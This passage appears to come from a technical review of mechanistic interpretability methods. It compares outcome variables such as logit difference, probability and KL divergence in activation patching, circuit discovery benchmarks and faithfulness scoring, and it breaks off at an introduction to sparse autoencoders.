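Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right continuation. They patched each head in turn, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and counted the head as detected if that effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. They detected the same five helpful heads whether they measured logit difference, probability or KL divergence. They also detected both harmful heads with logit difference and KL divergence, but only one of them, head 10.7, with probability.

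Head 11.10 escaped because of the floor at zero described earlier. In the corrupted run, the model gave the original right name an average probability of only 0.03. The effects of all the heads on this probability had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so:

- cutoff for a harmful head: 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027
- lowest effect that any head could have: 0 − 0.03 = −0.030
- effect of head 11.10: −0.022

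To count as harmful, a head had to cut the probability from 0.03 to below 0.003. Head 11.10 cut it to 0.008. If every prompt had started at exactly 0.03, that would be a fall of 1.3 in log-odds, less than the 2.3 needed for detection. The result also depends on the cutoff. Head 11.10's effect was about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so a cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations would have detected it, perhaps along with some irrelevant heads.

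Two further experiments support this explanation. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original correct name fell to 0.0005. Neither harmful head could then be detected using probability, though both could using logit difference. When they used noise instead, the correct name's probability started at 0.13, and both heads could be detected using probability. Patching in the opposite direction should also help, since the correct name's probability on clean prompts starts at 0.48 and can rise or fall from there. Zhang and Nanda did not test that direction.

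The comparison was repeated on two other tasks. In one, a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. In the other, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and must choose a number above 45. The table counts the heads detected under token replacement or, for the Python task, each detected combination of head and token position.

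| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence | Detected on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, second "John" replaced | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Indirect object, first "John" and "Mary" replaced | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Python documentation | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Later year | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In every row, probability gave a shorter list of heads, all of which were also detected on the other two outcome variables. This may be partly due to the detection rule: if a few heads have very large effects on probability, they raise the standard deviation and push the other heads below the cutoff. In the second row, KL divergence missed both harmful heads too, so its success in the first row doesn't make it a dependable way to find them.

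An outcome variable that identifies more heads isn't always better. On the task with years, earlier studies had found heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Probability missed 6.9, and logit difference added a fifth head, 10.4. But this task used an unusual "logit difference", the sum of the logits of all the later years minus the sum for all the earlier ones. With a starting year of 45, there are 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so a component that added 1 to every logit would raise the score by 9 without changing any probabilities. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports a version without this fault, the total probability of the acceptable years minus the total probability of the others, which always lies between −1 and 1.

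Dividing one probability by another causes a different distortion. For arithmetic in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a score from an earlier study. Part of that score divides the rise in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.051 counts as 50, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 counts as 5. Under token replacement, the probabilities in the corrupted run were usually tiny, and the map showed an extremely pronounced peak.

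### Patching a single direction

A patch can replace less than a whole component. Makelov and colleagues patched single directions in the activations of GPT-2 Small, using pairs of indirect-object prompts that differ only in which name comes first:

- "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The right answer is "Mary" in both. The model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second, and the patch swaps this information in order to make the model choose "John". The usual normalised effect would not work here, because the two unpatched runs have nearly the same logit difference and the denominator would be close to zero. Makelov and colleagues divide by the starting lead of the right name instead:

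fractional logit difference decrease = 1 − LD_patched / LD_original

Their second outcome variable, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name. It is a flip rate.

| What the patch replaces | Fractional logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
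| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, from gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Makelov and colleagues prefer the first score because three components with effects like the MLP direction's would together change the answer. But that direction turned out to be an illusion, because patching it activated a pathway that the model hardly uses.

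The third row is part of the evidence for that. If the model used the direction, removing the part that can't affect the output should barely change the patch's effect. Instead, the effect on the logit difference fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, and the flip rate fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. A researcher who measured only flips, the coarser outcome variable, would probably have dismissed the direction at 4.2% without running this test, and would have reached the right conclusion by accident.

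The search that found the MLP direction had also optimised the logit difference directly, which partly explains a high score on that outcome. The direction in the last row avoids this problem because it comes from the attention of the name mover heads and doesn't use the model's final output. That patch removed more than the whole lead on average but flipped fewer than half of the answers. An average above 100% doesn't guarantee a majority of flips, since prompts with a small initial lead can contribute fractions far above 100%.

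### The case for also measuring probability

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch can raise the logit difference by breaking the model. The model strongly favours the wrong answer in the corrupted run, so any patch that damages it indiscriminately moves the two answers' logits closer together, which looks like partial recovery. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and a patch does so much damage that every token gets the same logit. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is 3.5/7. The patch appears to have restored half of the behaviour, even though the right answer has a probability of only 0.00002 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

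*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules, counts a patch as a flip only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. It also reports the normalised logit difference, without this condition. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the two answers separately, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does so. For 160 pairs of prompts on Qwen3-4B, it reports the log-probability of each answer beside the logit difference, so readers can see whether a patch raised one or only lowered the other.

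Wiegreffe and colleagues argue more broadly for using both scales. They studied how three models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions. In their patching experiments, the two prompts contained the same question with the correct option in a different place, which changed the answer from, for example, "A" to "B". They also used vocabulary projection, which converts the model's state after each layer into scores for every token, as if that layer were the last.

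Probabilities separate a change in the answers from a change in every token's logit, and Wiegreffe and colleagues give two other reasons to use them. Probabilities show whether an answer is more likely than every other token in the vocabulary, and so whether a model that always picks the most likely token would write it. They also allow comparisons between models whose logits are on different scales.

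In Olmo 7B Instruct, layers 26 and 29 produced the largest increases in both the logit and the probability of the predicted letter. The final layer also raised that letter's logit, but it did the same for all tokens, so the probabilities did not change. A researcher who ranked layers by the right letter's raw logit would have wrongly credited the final layer with the answer. Similarly, the MLP layers raised the logits of all four answer letters together, while the attention layers separated the right letter from the others.

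A logit difference would have handled both cases correctly, but it can miss other effects. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. A logit difference between Q and Z could not have revealed this because it contains no information about A.

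### Newer and larger models

Zhang and Nanda tested no model with more than 6 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have repeated their comparison on a much larger one. The closest recent evidence comes from studies with other aims.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make a model abandon a correct answer after it reads a persuasive but false passage. They replaced each component's activation with the one from a neutral prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct option rose. In all four model families they tested, one or a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Llama-3, head 24 of layer 17 had the strongest effect.

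Using probability as the outcome variable may have shaped this finding. Sun, Kong and colleagues kept only the questions on which persuasion had worked, so the correct option always started out less likely than a wrong one and probably had a low probability. As in the indirect-object experiment, a low probability can rise a lot but fall only a little, so any head that works against the correct option would look unimportant on their map.

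The outcome variable made almost no difference in *Weight Patching*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They transplanted individual components from an instruction-tuned model into its base model to find which ones enable the model to obey an instruction such as writing only in capital letters. Their main outcome variable was how closely the base model's activations matched a direction associated with following the instruction. As a check on Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated the analysis with KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. The two analyses produced nearly identical maps of which components mattered, and the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were mostly the same.

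This is encouraging, because an internal similarity and a distance between output distributions are very different measurements. But the check covers only one task and one model, and it doesn't compare probability with logit difference, which disagreed in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. The study that ran the check also found that the choice of intervention affected the results much more than the choice of outcome variable. Transplanting activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while transplanting weights identified neurons in the early layers, and the two lists had limited overlap.

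*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives another example of agreement. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch without running the patched model. The paper compares these estimates with the true effects, and the relative errors for probability and log-probability never differed by more than 0.03%. It attributes this to the changes being small. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so two outcome variables that depend on the same logit differ only by a constant factor. The result concerns the accuracy of the estimates, not which components rank highest, but it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the scales diverged because the patches were large.

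Several recent studies report two or more outcomes. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) records whether the correct option becomes the top one and how far its logit moves relative to the average of the four options. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that state how sure they are, in ten categories such as "Highly likely". It measures the stated confidence, how often the first token changes, and the logit of the original category relative to the mean of the other nine. Measuring the stated confidence is useful because a change from "Highly likely" to the next category down is much smaller than a change to the bottom of the scale, and the rate of first-token changes treats them alike.

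### Searching for components and confirming a circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. In exploratory work, a researcher patches components one at a time to find which ones might be involved. In confirmatory work, the researcher already has a hypothesis about the circuit and patches many components at once to check whether the model still performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the outcome variable matters more in exploratory work because the researcher has to measure partial effects, which look very different on different scales. A confirmatory test should give a nearly yes-or-no answer on which all the outcome variables agree.

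Zhang and Nanda's results fit the first half of this argument, since all the disagreements they found arose in searches. Heimersheim and Nanda base the second half on experience and don't test it. It is most plausible for circuits that restore nearly all of the behaviour or nearly none of it. If a circuit restores half of the logit difference, for instance, the wrong answer may still have the higher logit, and the circuit would then count as a failure under a flip rate.

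Backup components make exploratory work harder. When a researcher disables an important head, other heads sometimes compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they make up about 70% of the loss. Suppose a head contributes 3 logits to an answer's lead of 3.5. Without backup, disabling the head would cut the lead to 0.5 and the answer's probability from 0.97 to 0.62. With backup, the lead falls only to 2.6 and the probability to 0.93. Backup therefore reduces the measured effect to 30% of its original size in logits, but to about 11% in probability. The model's top answer stays the same in both cases.

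Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several outcome variables, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. They regard agreement between the variables as stronger evidence than any single result, and trust logit difference most when the variables disagree. The pattern of disagreement can also help identify its cause. If a component has a large effect on the logit difference and almost none on probability, it may be acting where the probability is saturated, or its patch may have broken the model. Checking the log-probabilities of the two answers will usually distinguish these cases.

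## Does the outcome variable decide which circuit-finding method is best?

Patching components one at a time shows which components matter, but not whether a chosen set could do the task without the rest. To test that, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to the input of a later component. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, too many to check by hand, so researchers have built automatic methods and compare the circuits they find. Each method uses an outcome variable to decide which edges to keep, and the tester uses one, sometimes a different one, to score the finished circuit.

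### How much of the score does a circuit recover?

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if the model performs the task just as well after a researcher corrupts every edge outside the circuit. The model reads the clean prompt, but the edges outside the circuit carry activations from a corrupted prompt. If *m* is the score for the task, usually a logit difference, then

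faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m_full is the score of the intact model and m_empty is its score when every edge is corrupted. A value of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit matches the full model.

The ratio has no upper or lower limit. Suppose the full model gives the right name a lead of 3.5 logits over the wrong one, and the empty circuit gives it a lead of 0. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower this lead might have a lead of 4.9, for a score of 140%. A circuit that keeps those heads but loses most of the ones that raise the lead might have a lead of −0.7, for a score of −20%. A circuit that scores 140% isn't more faithful than one that scores 100%, because it outperforms the model it is supposed to explain.

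Papers also differ on the formula. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) follows the original work on the indirect-object task and divides m_circuit by m_full, without first subtracting m_empty from each. This makes little difference if the corrupted prompt leaves both names about equally likely. But suppose the right name leads by 3.5 logits in the full model, and the wrong name leads by 3.5 on the corrupted prompt. A circuit that gives the right name a lead of 1.75 then scores 50% without the subtraction and 75% with it.

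### Matching two answers but not the others

A circuit can recover the whole logit difference and still get most of the output wrong. In this invented example, the right answer is "Mary", the wrong one is "John", and the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0.

| | "Mary" | "John" | All other tokens | Logit difference | Faithfulness | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
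| Full model | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 3.56 | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.928 | 3.56 | 100% | 1.32 |
| Circuit B | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 2.30 | 65% | 0.03 |

The KL figures assume that the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Circuit A matches the full model's logit difference exactly, but it cuts the probabilities of both names by a factor of ten. If the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.05, circuit A would give it 0.17 and would predict "the" instead of "Mary". Circuit B is much better on KL divergence and worse on logit difference.

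If the KL divergence between a circuit and the model is exactly zero, the circuit also matches the model on every other outcome computed from probabilities. Recovering 100% of the model's logit difference only guarantees that the circuit gives the right odds between the two names. That may be enough, since a circuit can explain how the model favors one name over the other without explaining how it predicts that a name comes next.

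### Searching with KL divergence

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which prunes a model edge by edge:

1. Start with all the edges and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge entering a component, replace its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's output and the pruned model's output.
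4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out permanently.

On the later-year task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Conmy and colleagues also ran the search with each task's own metric in place of KL divergence. They judged the results by how well the search separated the edges of hand-found circuits from all other edges. Neither choice was better on every task. ACDC did well with the task's own metric on the Python documentation task, but on the indirect-object task it did worse with that task's metric, logit difference, than with KL divergence.

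The rule in step 4 may explain the second result. If the search is set to keep the logit difference high, removing a head that works against the right name counts as an improvement, so the search drops it, even though the hand-found circuit includes such heads. KL divergence penalizes any departure from the original output, so a search that uses it tends to keep these heads. It can still drop some, because once earlier deletions have lowered the logit difference, removing one of these heads can bring the output back towards the original.

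### Why attribution patching fails with KL divergence

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge is

(a′ − a) · ∇L

where *a* and *a′* are the outputs of the edge's source component on the clean and corrupted prompts. ∇L is the slope of a loss *L* with respect to the input of the edge's destination, measured on the clean prompt. To use logit difference, the researcher sets *L* to minus the logit difference.

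KL divergence does not work as the loss. If *p* is the original distribution and *q* the distribution after a change, the slope of the divergence with respect to the changed logit of token *j* is

∂KL/∂z′ⱼ = qⱼ − pⱼ

On the clean prompt nothing has changed yet, so *q* equals *p* and the slope is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the slope is also zero at every component, so every edge gets a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reaches the same conclusion without the algebra. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero on the clean run, so the clean run is a minimum, where the slope must be zero. The paper uses task-specific metrics instead of KL divergence.

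Suppose a two-class model gives its answer a probability of 0.90, and corrupting one edge lowers the logit difference by 1. The probability falls to 0.768 and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.059. EAP estimates the rise in KL divergence as 0, but it estimates the fall in logit difference exactly if the edge's effect on the logit difference is linear.

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, avoids this by borrowing from integrated gradients. It measures the slope at several blends of the two prompts and averages the results:

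(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summing over k = 1 to m

Here *x* and *x′* are the vectors that represent the clean and corrupted prompts, and Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. The last of the five points is the clean prompt, where the slope of the KL divergence is still zero. At the other four, the output differs from the original, so the slope isn't zero. In the example above, if the blending changes the logit difference linearly, the five slopes give an estimate of 0.046, which is fairly close to the true 0.059, and more steps would bring it closer.

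The outcome variable therefore decides whether EAP is usable, since it works with logit difference but is useless with KL divergence. EAP-IG can also help with other losses, because any loss may happen to be flat at the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, scoring three by logit difference and three by a difference in probabilities. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on both kinds of task. Circuits based on exact patching, which EAP and EAP-IG approximate, were sometimes more faithful than either method's.

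### One outcome variable, two summaries

The largest comparison of circuit-finding methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It scores every circuit by logit difference, using the faithfulness ratio above, on four tasks and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that no metric is perfect and cite Zhang and Nanda's experiments as their reason for choosing logit difference.

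Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size and summarise the curve in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 100%. Zero is best, so it penalises overshooting as much as falling short.

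They argue that earlier papers mixed up these two goals, calling both faithfulness. Someone who wants to know what helps a model do a task should use CPR, and someone who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance, should use CMD.

If the same circuits never score above 100% at any size, CMD is exactly 1 − CPR, so the two summaries rank methods identically. They can disagree only when some circuits score above 100%. For example, a method whose circuits score 150% at every size has a CPR of 1.5, which looks excellent, and a CMD of 0.5, which is poor.

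The table shows the methods that Mueller and colleagues ran on all eleven combinations of model and task. The averages are computed here from their published scores. The last two columns are for Llama-3.1 8B on simple multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt.

| Method | Mean CPR | Mean CMD | CPR, Llama multiple choice | CMD, Llama multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
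| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

"Node" methods score neurons rather than edges. The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, and it does not intervene on the model.

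On average, the best method and the two worst are the same on both summaries, and only the middle of the table changes order. On single tasks the changes can be much larger. The two node methods have the highest CPR of all on Llama's multiple-choice questions, but both versions of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG in the table beat them on CMD. (The averages also hide differences of scale. A CPR of 3.20 on one task counts for as much as several ordinary scores, which is why the public leaderboard squashes each score before averaging.)

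Part of this reversal comes from how the circuits were built rather than from the summaries. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues built circuits from the edges with the highest scores. For CMD, they used the edges with the largest absolute scores, to include harmful ones. The two figures for a method therefore often describe different circuits. For example, one method has a reported CPR of 1.87 and a reported CMD of 0.33, but a single circuit curve with that CPR must have a CMD of at least 0.87. Hanna and colleagues had already noted that taking only the highest scores finds circuits that perform better but discards components that lower performance.

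### Training on one outcome and testing on another

Some methods learn a mask over all the edges together instead of scoring each edge separately. They gradually switch off edges while limiting the change in the model's output, which they usually measure by KL divergence. The example in *MIB* is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), whose training loss adds a KL divergence to a penalty for using many edges.

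*MIB* scores circuits by logit difference. On the indirect-object task, circuits that UGS trained to match the whole output distribution also matched the logit difference between two names. Their CMD was 0.03 for both GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, about as good as EAP-IG's. Their CPR was 0.97 and 0.98, well below EAP-IG's 1.85 and 1.63. Mueller and colleagues find the lower CPR unsurprising, because UGS learns to preserve the model's behaviour rather than to find only helpful components.

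The pattern reversed on multiple-choice questions with Qwen, where UGS had the highest CPR (1.17) but a worse CMD (0.20) than the three best attribution methods (0.05 to 0.08). Two tasks are too few to say how well training on KL divergence carries over to a test on logit difference. The benchmark also can't show which method would score best on KL divergence, because all its circuit scores on these tasks use logit differences.

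Mueller and colleagues ran one check that doesn't rely on an output score. They trained a small six-layer model to implement a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations scored highest, at 0.81. The version that blends inputs, which had the best average elsewhere, scored 0.71. Patching every edge exactly scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores, yet it had the best CPR and CMD on GPT-2 Small for the indirect-object task. The six-layer model is only one artificial model, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered from using fewer examples. Still, a method can evidently do well on logit difference in one model and fail to find the right edges in another.

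### Locating a variable instead of a circuit

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. One hypothesis is that a model adding 17 and 25 stores a "carry the one" variable. To test it, the researcher replaces the values of the features said to hold this variable with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

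The outcome variable is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such replacements after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. This is stricter than a flip rate, because the answer has to change to a specific value, and on some prompts it has to stay the same. Like a flip rate, it doesn't count partial effects.

The indirect-object task is an exception. Mueller and colleagues use the hypothesis to predict the logit difference, then measure the squared error between this prediction and the model's actual logit difference. Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn directions in the model's activations, had the lowest error for both variables tested. It was also the best method on most of the accuracy tests. On accuracy, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. The published results for the indirect-object task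 don't include sparse autoencoders, so they can't show whether these features would do better on a continuous outcome.

In at least one case, averaging over layers made more difference than the outcome variable. The researchers tried to locate Gemma-2 2B's final answer on easy science questions. Averaged over layers, distributed alignment search was 88% accurate, and replacing the whole activation vector was 63% accurate. In each method's best layer, replacing the whole vector did better, with 100% accuracy against 94% for distributed alignment search. This is probably because the whole vector already contains the other prompt's answer close to the output, so replacing it changes the model's answer whether or not anyone has isolated the right variable.

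### Is it the outcome variable or the ablation?

Miller and colleagues kept the outcome variable fixed for most of their experiments and changed how they removed the rest of the model. Their main case was the hand-found circuit for the indirect-object task, which had originally recovered 87% of the logit difference. The original test replaced the outputs of whole heads with their averages over other prompts, separately at each position in the sentence.

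| Change to the test | Effect on the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% when positions stay separate |
| Use activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over a larger set of prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of taking the percentage of the averages | Substantially higher |

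The last row concerns how results are summarized across prompts, which can change the score greatly. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.01 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.51. The ratio of the averages is 3.51/4.01, or 88%. The average of the two separate ratios, 75% and 5,100%, is 2,588%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

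The original circuit could thus have looked nearly complete, badly incomplete or better than the model without any change in the outcome variable. Miller and colleagues conclude that the metric matters too, but they have much less evidence for that. On two other circuits, they used two outcome variables, accuracy and the probability of the right answer, but they didn't use them to compare circuit-finding methods.

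One of those circuits recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. When Miller and colleagues kept no circuit and replaced the model's activations with averages, accuracy was roughly 33%, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations favored the wrong answer. Accuracy was also 0% when they kept the circuit and used these activations for the rest of the model. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the accuracy that the same ablation produces with no circuit.

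The ablation can change which circuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny models whose workings are fully known because researchers compiled them from short programs instead of training them. ACDC did badly at first but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to an edge in one model that carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge looks unnecessary when activations are swapped in from another prompt, whereas setting the activations to zero removes that information. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits with the same ablation the methods used, ACDC and two rival methods recovered them perfectly.

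The same issue affects the indirect-object task. Zero ablation removes what all the prompts have in common, including the information that a name comes next, so a circuit has to supply that information itself. Mean ablation leaves it in place. A tester who used zero ablation and measured the logit difference between two names might not notice if the circuit failed to supply this information, as with circuit A above.

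*MIB* allows a cleaner comparison between methods. Two of its three versions of EAP differ only in the ablation used in the search. The first uses activations from another prompt, as the final test does, and the second uses averages. The first had a mean CPR of 0.93 and a mean CMD of 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.19 for the second. Switching to averages moved EAP from third to sixth place on CPR.

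### Which edges does the tester keep?

A tester also has to decide what counts as keeping a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two options. An edge-level test keeps only the edges the method selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, so it restores many connections the method had discarded.

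Researchers ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to continue with "D". The source-level test raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points over the edge-level test. Both tests measured accuracy, so the whole gap came from the extra edges in the source-level test. A ranking that scored one method at the source level and another at the edge level would therefore not show which method is better.

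The study also weakens the case for judging a method by its overlap with a reference circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. The circuits had noticeably different edges, yet edges found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others too. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. If several circuits perform equally well, a method hasn't necessarily failed when it finds one that differs from the reference. Hanna and colleagues argued earlier that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

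### Scores for individual prompts

A circuit can score well on average but poorly on individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measured unfaithfulness separately for each prompt, as the distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1. On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, unfaithfulness in GPT-2 Small rose from 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit to about 80 with a larger one.

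The outcome variable here was the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. It lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit and the model can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 therefore requires a denominator of 0.025 or less. The prompt scored so badly because the full model's output barely changed between the clean and corrupted versions.

Wu and colleagues confirmed this across three tasks and two models. Extreme ratios usually occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero, while the gap between circuit and model tended to grow with that effect. Ranking prompts by ratio or by gap can therefore give opposite results. If the full effect is 0.90 on one prompt and the circuit produces 0.70, the gap is 0.20 and the unfaithfulness is 22%. If the full effect is 0.01 on another prompt and the circuit produces 0.05, the gap is only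 0.04 but the unfaithfulness is 400%. Wu and colleagues conclude that these extreme scores are mostly harmless, and that the ratio is better for following one prompt as its circuit grows than for comparing prompts.

They also introduced CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG combines its slopes. EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, whereas CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moves in that step. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, but they differed in stability. When Wu and colleagues drew new prompts from the same dataset and searched again, CEAP's circuits overlapped with its earlier ones at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

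Wu and colleagues repeated their experiments with KL divergence and report no qualitative difference in their conclusions. This is some of the most direct evidence that the outcome variable may not matter much in circuit discovery, although it is a single remark without figures. They left KL divergence out of the main results because it was sometimes infinite. In theory, the softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, but a computer rounds a small enough probability down to zero. If the new distribution has a zero for a token to which the original model gave any probability, the divergence from the original to the new distribution is infinite.

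### Rounding errors in small KL scores

KL divergence can also be inaccurate when it is finite. It is roughly proportional to the square of a small change, so with two classes that each have a probability of one half, an edge that changes the logit difference by 0.001 produces a divergence of only about 0.0000001. The computer calculates this number by adding much larger positive and negative terms that almost cancel, and the rounding errors in those terms can be larger than the result.

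Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured errors in KL divergence scores computed in PyTorch, the most common software for this work. They removed edges one at a time, scored each removal with a standard circuit-discovery library, and compared the score with a more precise calculation. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%.

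| Model and task | Arithmetic | Edges with a wrong score | True top 1,000 edges recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 32-bit | 19.3% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 16-bit | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 32-bit | 45.8% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 16-bit | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium, indirect object | 32-bit | 58.8% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium, indirect object | 16-bit | 81.1% | 37.5% |

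In 32-bit arithmetic, the default, thousands of edges had negative scores, which is mathematically impossible, but the top 1,000 edges were exactly right. The errors were in scores below about 0.000001, so they matter for a method like ACDC only if its threshold is that low. Rounding then partly determines which edges it keeps. In 16-bit arithmetic, the errors also affected the top of the ranking, and the share of wrong scores was a poor measure of how much. On the later-year task, only 6.8% of the scores were wrong, but 30% of the top 1,000 edges were missing.

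A logit difference is much less affected by this problem because it shrinks in proportion to the change rather than its square. Yang, Tang and colleagues also showed that the problem can be fixed while keeping KL divergence, by calculating it directly from the logits as a sum of terms that can't be negative. With this version, at least 99.9% of the top 1,000 edges were correct in every 16-bit test in the table.

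## Do features that move output scores also change what a model writes?

Circuit studies usually measure only the score for one predicted token, such as how much higher a model scores "Mary" than "John". But users read whole replies, and a component can shift one token's score without changing the reply. Research on sparse autoencoders is useful for checking how often this happens, because researchers evaluate the features these autoencoders find both by next-token measures and by the text a model writes when they turn a feature up.

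### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder re-describes a layer's activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. For an activation vector *x*, an encoder computes the feature activations *a*, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

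a = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D a + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

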